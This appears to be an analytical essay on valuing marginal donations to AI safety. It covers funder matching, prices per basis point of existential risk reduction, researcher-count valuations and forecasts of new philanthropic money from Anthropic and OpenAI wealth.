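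Karnofsky's arithmetic partly supports the objection. With the same 5% return, spending all the money in ten years means spending about 13% of the starting capital each year, and doing so in five means about 23%. Anyone who expects the decisive period to end within a decade should therefore accept a much lower bar than someone planning for 20 to 50 years. Open Philanthropy replied that the main obstacle was a shortage of staff, and that it could not find enough qualified candidates for its AI jobs. Another commenter pointed out that it could also give away more dollars per hour of staff time. A large, slightly weaker grant may then be better than several small, excellent ones, because the small ones take more staff time.

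### When another funder reacts

A simple formula captures how other funders' reactions change the value of a donation. Let L be the value of the next dollar at the LTFF, and m the value of the next dollar in Open Philanthropy's other grants. If a donor's dollar causes Open Philanthropy to move r of its own dollars to the LTFF, the donor achieves

L + r(L − m).

The first L is the good done by the donor's own dollar. Each dollar that Open Philanthropy moves to the LTFF does L of good there instead of the m it would have done elsewhere.

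| Open Philanthropy's response to $1 | r | Value of the donor's dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws $1 | −1 | m |
| Does nothing | 0 | L |
| Adds $1 | 1 | 2L − m |
| Adds $2 | 2 | 3L − 2m |

The situation in the first row has happened. Open Philanthropy was discussing a grant to an organization, unnamed in the account, that then received $200,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy responded by offering the amount for a smaller version of the budget, minus the $200,000. It broke no promise, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money had in effect funded Open Philanthropy's other grants. When Habryka advised that fund, he tried to reduce this problem. If he wanted a group to have A dollars and another funder wanted it to have B, he would give half of A and expect the other funder to give half of B.

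The LTFF had faced the same risk, since raising an extra dollar could lead Open Philanthropy to give it a dollar less. In August 2023 Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a match of two dollars for each dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months, to make the LTFF less dependent on Open Philanthropy. In calebp (2023), *EA Funds organisational update*, Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy said that the matching money would otherwise probably have gone to its other longtermist grants.

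A donor who thinks those other grants are worthless (m = 0) should value a matched dollar at 3L. One who thinks they are as good as the LTFF's (m = L) should value it at L, the same as an unmatched dollar. The LTFF therefore asked people to give elsewhere if they knew of an opportunity one to three times as good as its own marginal grants, with the exact multiple depending on how much they valued Open Philanthropy's grants.

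This range leaves out the possibility that Open Philanthropy's other grants were better. If m is 1.5 times L, the matched dollar achieves nothing on balance. In the comments on Linch and calebp's appeal, Michael St. Jules suspected that the LTFF no longer met Open Philanthropy's new bar and that the match was a kind of farewell grant. Parikh thought the offer of a match suggested the opposite, but admitted he didn't have a good sense of where the money would otherwise go.

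The match was also capped, and donors had reached the cap by December 21, more than a month before the deadline. If later donors would have claimed whatever matching money an early donor left, the early donor's dollar brought in no extra money from Open Philanthropy and was worth roughly L after all, though nobody could have been sure of that in August.

### Grants that Good Ventures leaves to others

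In October 2025 Open Philanthropy made a bolder claim about what outside donors could achieve. In Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), staff wrote that they could typically recommend grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. They gave four reasons:

- Good Ventures declined some promising grants, for example to some conservative policy groups.
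- Many policy groups needed funders from their own country or political side, and many grantees wanted only a minority of their money from one source.
- Outside donors could correct Open Philanthropy's mistakes. It had been slow to expand technical safety funding, and was glad that a smaller fund had not waited.
- The whole field was short of money. Climate philanthropy received about 20 times as much.

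The second reason can create an unofficial match. If a group won't take more than half its budget from Good Ventures, another donor's dollar lets it accept one more from Good Ventures. The donor's dollar is then worth 2L − m, where L is now the value of a marginal dollar to the group and m is the value of a dollar in Good Ventures' marginal grant. That equals twice m only if L is already 1.5 times m, and five times m only if L is already three times m. The match therefore accounts for only part of the claimed advantage. The fourth reason accounts for none of it, because a shortage across the whole field also raises the value of Good Ventures' next dollar.

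Benjamin Todd, a recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, had made a similar case in December 2024. His *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* lists work that Good Ventures had stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on digital sentience, high school outreach, and groups in the "rationality" community such as Lightcone. Others received nothing or less than they could use, including many think tanks outside the United States, some technical research groups, and political campaigns, to which foundations can't contribute. A busy foundation could easily miss new organizations needing under $250,000.

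Todd guessed that many groups in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and estimated that they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the 2024 round. On Berger's logarithmic assumption, having a quarter of the money would make the next dollar four times as valuable. Todd's lower figure makes sense if the remaining donors had already moved toward these groups. He would have been happy to see SecureBio, which works on biological risk, get $1 million in the round instead of $250,000, and he said Non-Trivial, which runs high school outreach, was $1 million short. He did not necessarily recommend every group he named, and he expected other donors to cover the most pressing gaps better within a couple of years.

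Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy disputed one popular example, right-of-center AI policy work. He wrote in November 2024, posting as lukeprog, that his team had searched for years for good projects of this kind and found only a few, although millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for them. If he was right, another donor's dollar would have added little there, even if Good Ventures was reluctant to fund the work. A critic answered that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and that its reluctance discouraged people from starting such groups. Muehlhauser denied the 95% figure, especially for his own team. Both could be partly right, because money that is available only after a group exists may not persuade anyone to start one.

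Open Philanthropy published no calculation behind the range of 2 to 5. Its staff compared grants they had picked for outside donors with Good Ventures' marginal grant, using their own estimates of both. They invited donors giving at least $250,000 a year to ask for such advice, and someone who gives $5,000 to a well-known group has little reason to expect the same multiple. The multiple should also shrink as more outside donors take the advice, since the best neglected grants will presumably be funded first. The claim is plausible for a large donor willing to fund what Good Ventures won't, but 2 looks much easier to defend than 5.

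### Closing a fund without lowering its bar

The LTFF closed in August 2026. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its managers could spend the remaining money without having to "significantly lower" their bar. A fund that is winding down may have to support weak applications because it has no later rounds to save for. But the LTFF's remaining money was less than four months' spending at its 2023 target, and Lightcone Commons gave its managers a much larger pool of projects to choose from.

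The announcement also explains why the old threshold would mean little to a successor. The managers retired the fund's name because its track record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, and a new team's score of 2.9 could reflect a quite different standard. The old team's list also had gaps, because grants to individuals, to companies, or for work close to politics could create legal trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. The announcement's author had come to limit what he would consider for that reason, although such grants often excited him most.

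## Pricing risk reduction and allowing for future money

A donor can't tell from an LTFF score of 2.9 whether an AI safety grant beats one for tracking asteroids or handing out mosquito nets. A price per basis point of risk reduction would help. If a $10 million grant lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe by half a basis point, or 0.005 percentage points, it costs $20 million per basis point, and a funder can compare that with any other way of reducing the risk. Published prices range from a few million dollars to more than $70 billion per basis point, largely because people were answering different questions.

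### What a basis point is worth and what it costs

With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation, even ignoring future generations. Sempere separates three questions that a price could answer. The table gives rough answers, assuming that each person has 40 years left to live:

| Question | Calculation | Price per basis point |
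|---|---|---|
| What is the reduction worth? | 800,000 lives × 40 years × $100,000 a year | $3.2 trillion |
| When does it beat global health spending? | 800,000 lives × $5,000 to save a life | $4 billion |
| How cheaply can donors buy it? | cost of the best projects that still need money | unknown |

Sempere compares this to buying headphones. He once estimated that a good pair was worth at least $6,000 to him, but excellent ones cost less than $500, so he has no reason to pay $6,000. A donor choosing between AI safety groups likewise needs the price in the last row. Sempere suspects that people have overvalued longtermist projects by using a figure from one of the other rows.

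Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, told an interviewer that the organization valued saving the world at $200 trillion, which makes a one-in-10,000 chance of saving it worth $20 billion. Her example was research to speed up the response to new pathogens, which she considered a conservative case and less cost-effective than work on AI. At that price, saving a person alive today costs $25,000, about five times what a good health charity spends to save a life. The research is therefore more cost-effective than mosquito nets only for someone who also values future generations.

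In 2021, Linch Zhang gave a range of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point of risk reduction, which comes closer to the price a donor needs. Zhang was comfortable funding work at $100 million, leaned toward funding urgent work at $300 million, and leaned slightly against funding work at $1 billion. Zhang started from a project that people had recently come to consider worth funding, but its effect on the risk was a guess. A year later, Zhang thought the price should probably be higher and worried that people would base large decisions on the estimate.

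### Dividing the budget by the risk

Sempere's lowest threshold imagines that funders spend all their money and bring existential risk down to zero. He put the money at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk at 7% to 30%. The midpoints are $9 billion and 18.5%, or 1,850 basis points, so

$9 billion ÷ 1,850 ≈ $5 million per basis point.

His simulation over the full ranges gives an average of $5.4 million per basis point. This is the minimum funders should be willing to pay, because if they refuse to pay more than the average they can afford, they will have money left over unless every basis point costs exactly that much. A project that really offered a basis point for $5 million would be a bargain.

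This ratio describes a budget and doesn't measure what research achieves. A $100 billion budget would raise it to $54 million without making any project better or worse. Doubling the risk would halve the ratio, even though safety work would presumably be more valuable.

At the other extreme, Sempere imagines a project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and removes all the risk. That costs roughly $3 billion per basis point. He would reject anything more expensive per basis point, since it couldn't solve the problem even if all of humanity worked on it.

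### From the average price to the next one

His other main model uses the field's past spending and results. Suppose 2,000 people have worked on AI safety for an average of 5 years at $100,000 a year each, and together they have reduced the risk by 50 basis points. Their work would have cost $1 billion, or $20 million per basis point.

These inputs are illustrative round numbers within Sempere's ranges, and nobody has measured the 50 basis points. If the field has achieved only 5, the price is $200 million per basis point. Sempere allowed anything from 1 to 200, and his simulated prices have a median of $27 million but a mean of $94 billion, because in some runs the field achieved almost nothing. He also concedes that the field may have made matters worse by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become, in which case a price per basis point makes no sense.

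Even if every input is right, $20 million is an average. To get from there to the next basis point, one has to assume a shape for the returns. Suppose that spending x dollars reduces the risk by

k·ln(1 + x/$50 million) basis points.

For $1 billion to have bought 50 basis points, k must be about 16.4. The price of further risk reduction is then ($50 million + x)/k per basis point:

| Spent so far | Price at the margin |
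|---|---|
| Nothing | $3 million |
| $100 million | $9 million |
| $1 billion | $64 million |
| $2 billion | $125 million |

A donor who gives now pays $64 million per basis point, more than three times the average. The $50 million in the formula is also illustrative. With the same spending and the same 50 basis points, using $500 million instead lowers the marginal price to $33 million, and using $5 million raises it to $107 million.

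Returns are logarithmic if each halving of the funding bar doubles the amount of work worth funding, which may be roughly true. Berger also assumes logarithmic returns where data are lacking.

But the curve may shift over time. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, reported that its technical safety team tripled its staff in a year and more than tripled its grants, while the spread of impact per dollar stayed about the same. On a fixed logarithmic curve, with Coefficient as the only funder, the value of the next dollar would have fallen by over two-thirds. This is weak evidence, because Hazell was judging his own organization's grants soon after it made them, but it fits with the idea that new researchers and more capable AI systems keep creating new projects. It is also unclear why $1 billion of past spending should lower the value of this year's opportunities, since a paper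 from 2018 doesn't use up a project that somebody thought of last month. In a very young field, early grants can also raise the value of later ones by producing mentors and managers.

### Counting researchers instead

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has also evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked his readers to value things in extra technical alignment researchers graduating from a program like MATS, instead of in basis points. He got 61 replies from people with experience in the field and kept 50. Most of the people he excluded had failed a comprehension check. The median respondent thought that $1 million in the hands of a good grantmaker was worth eight such researchers, or $125,000 each. Alexander warned that the estimates varied widely and were only a very rough starting point.

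A commenter familiar with MATS's selection process pointed out that even $100,000 is four to five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort, which seems to show that MATS should grow. Another commenter thought MATS probably should get more money but objected to this inference, because the survey asked about a typical graduate and the next person admitted is usually weaker. Most participants have also spent dozens or hundreds of hours preparing, often with help that somebody else paid for.

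The defender of MATS replied that applicants have no single ranking, because mentors choose by their own criteria and rarely compete for the same people. A larger cohort can also bring in a mentor whom the program would otherwise have turned away. The sixth cohort was the largest so far and, according to mentors, the most skilled. The defender thought the marginal participant was at least 80% as valuable as a typical one.

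That discount alone doesn't settle the dispute. Suppose an extra place costs $25,000 and the participant is worth 80% of a typical graduate. MATS then adds the equivalent of a researcher for about $31,000, well under $125,000. But suppose others have also spent $50,000 preparing the participant, and half of such people would have entered the field anyway. The cost per researcher is then $75,000 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or about $188,000, and the grantmaker should get the money instead. The survey didn't cover earlier spending on participants or how many would have entered the field anyway.

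Some of the survey's other answers look odd. The median respondent valued a 5-percentile improvement in American AI policy at only about $8.1 million. One reader, who admitted to being biased, found this extremely implausible because the United States can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies.

### How much new money is coming

All these prices depend on how much other donors will give. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees held about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. According to TNW, paying out 10% a year would produce about $37 billion in annual giving, which could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and payout rates rose. Berger's figure of $40 billion comes from this same model, so it isn't an independent estimate.

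The 10% figure is the weakest part. Bridgespan (2026) reports that American households with at least $500 million give away 1.2% of their assets a year. A speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* makes the same objection, but thinks the forecast could be far too low or far too high.

Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity. That 80% was worth $112 billion at the offering price, and paying out 10% of it each year would yield $11 billion. If they instead gave 1.2% of all their equity, the rate at which other very rich households give, the total would be about $1.7 billion. Either sum would have to cover every cause they support. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares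 until spring, so little of the windfall has reached charities yet.

Two other large pools of money may do less for AI safety than their size suggests. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the offering price, but the announcement's main example of how the fund could be used is helping workers displaced by AI. Anthropic also intends to keep its safety research inside the company. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, but AI resilience is one of three initial programs, alongside work on curing diseases.

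Pierre Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, estimates how much would reach AI safety, narrowly defined. In his base case, annual funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays flat. The field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion in 2028, and its capacity doesn't catch up until 2033, by which time about $20 billion has had to wait or go elsewhere. He presents this as a scenario, not a forecast.

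Chuzeville's analysis already looks dated. It assumed that both the founders' and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth would become available in 2028, and its main result left out Anthropic's employees. His limit on how much the field can use also looks low. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and building the field in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. This doesn't prove him wrong, because many of these grants cover several years and committing money is easier than spending it well, but it does show that a single funder thinks it can find good uses for more than he allowed the whole field in 2028.

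### Spending now or later

Coefficient says it is speeding up mainly because AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years and because organizations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization that Geoffrey Irving leads. Coefficient also approved, 12 days after the first conversation, $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety.

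Suppose annual funding rises tenfold in two years while the number of good projects stays the same. If returns are logarithmic, a dollar today does ten times as much good as a dollar in two years. Invested at 5% a year, today's dollar would grow to about $1.10, so spending it now would do about nine times as much good as waiting. But if the number of good projects also grows tenfold, the next dollar in two years could be as useful as one today, and waiting would be slightly better because of the interest. Much of the benefit of early grants is that they make this growth in projects possible.

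Waiting can also pay off because assets may grow. In February, when Anthropic was valued at $380 billion, its founders' pledges were worth about $38 billion, and holding the shares until November roughly tripled that amount. Another reason to wait is that the expected money might never come. People left their jobs to work on AI safety because of FTX's promises, and when the money vanished, more people were competing for less funding. A donor who still had money then could do an unusual amount of good with it, which is one reason for an S-process evaluator to put a high value on "hold".

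Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a model of this choice in 2022, weighing investment returns against the chance that advanced AI arrives before funders have spent their money. They tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. Funders were spending at most 3% at the time. The model contained errors, so the percentages deserve little weight.

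If Coefficient is right that money is worth more now, it should accept weaker AI grants today than it would if it expected no new donors. It halved its bar for global health in July, but it announced no change to its bar for AI grants when it described its AI expansion, and it still expects to turn down many good proposals. Its commitments have nearly tripled in a year, perhaps because there are more good projects, because it used to miss many of them for lack of staff, or because its bar has in practice fallen. Outsiders can't tell which, because it doesn't publish the bar for AI grants.

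### What is in short supply?

The value of the next dollar also depends on what the field lacks. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the LTFF at EA Funds, thinks the field lacks organizations. There are many courses and fellowships for individuals, but far less help for people who want to start an organization, and a good founder may prefer a secure job to months of uncertain fundraising. The fund believes it could use several times the roughly $1 million it started with. But its grants are small, so even if it is right about the shortage, it can absorb only a tiny part of the money in Ransohoff's forecast.

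Coefficient's staff put more emphasis on grantmakers. In a hiring appeal this spring, they estimated that a new AI grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and that hiring one fewer usually meant leaving the money in an account for another year. This puzzled Alexander, who named five organizations, including MATS and the evaluation group METR, that he thought could each use another $10 million. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary evaluators move millions after a month or two of work. He reasoned that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this is easy, and that the fund may be doing harm if it is hard.

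The reply was that a good group may have a funding gap because it wants other donors, because its extra work falls below Coefficient's bar, or because nobody has had time to review it again. Creating new organizations also takes the staff far longer than judging applications. An outside donor should therefore ask a group why Coefficient hasn't filled its gap, since a dollar is worth much more to a group waiting for a review than to one whose plans fell below the bar.

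Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, doubts that more evaluator hours would solve the problem. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, he argues that the field most needs people who notice and act on important things others have overlooked. He thinks full-time grantmakers struggle to do this because they spend little time on research or running organizations. If he is right, hiring many more full-time grantmakers will mostly produce more grants like those funders already make. Coefficient's experience with its larger technical team suggests that such grants can still be good.

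Others argue that research groups now have plenty of money but political advocacy doesn't. As a private foundation, Good Ventures faces tight limits on funding lobbying and campaigns. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares in its new fund for lobbying or political giving. Some critics expect donors whose wealth comes from Anthropic to avoid groups that want to stop the development of more powerful AI. A private donor who can support such work faces less competition from large funders, although a campaign that backfires could leave the field worse off. Anthropic's employees can still give to political groups as individuals, and if many do so after the spring, advocacy may not stay short of money for long.
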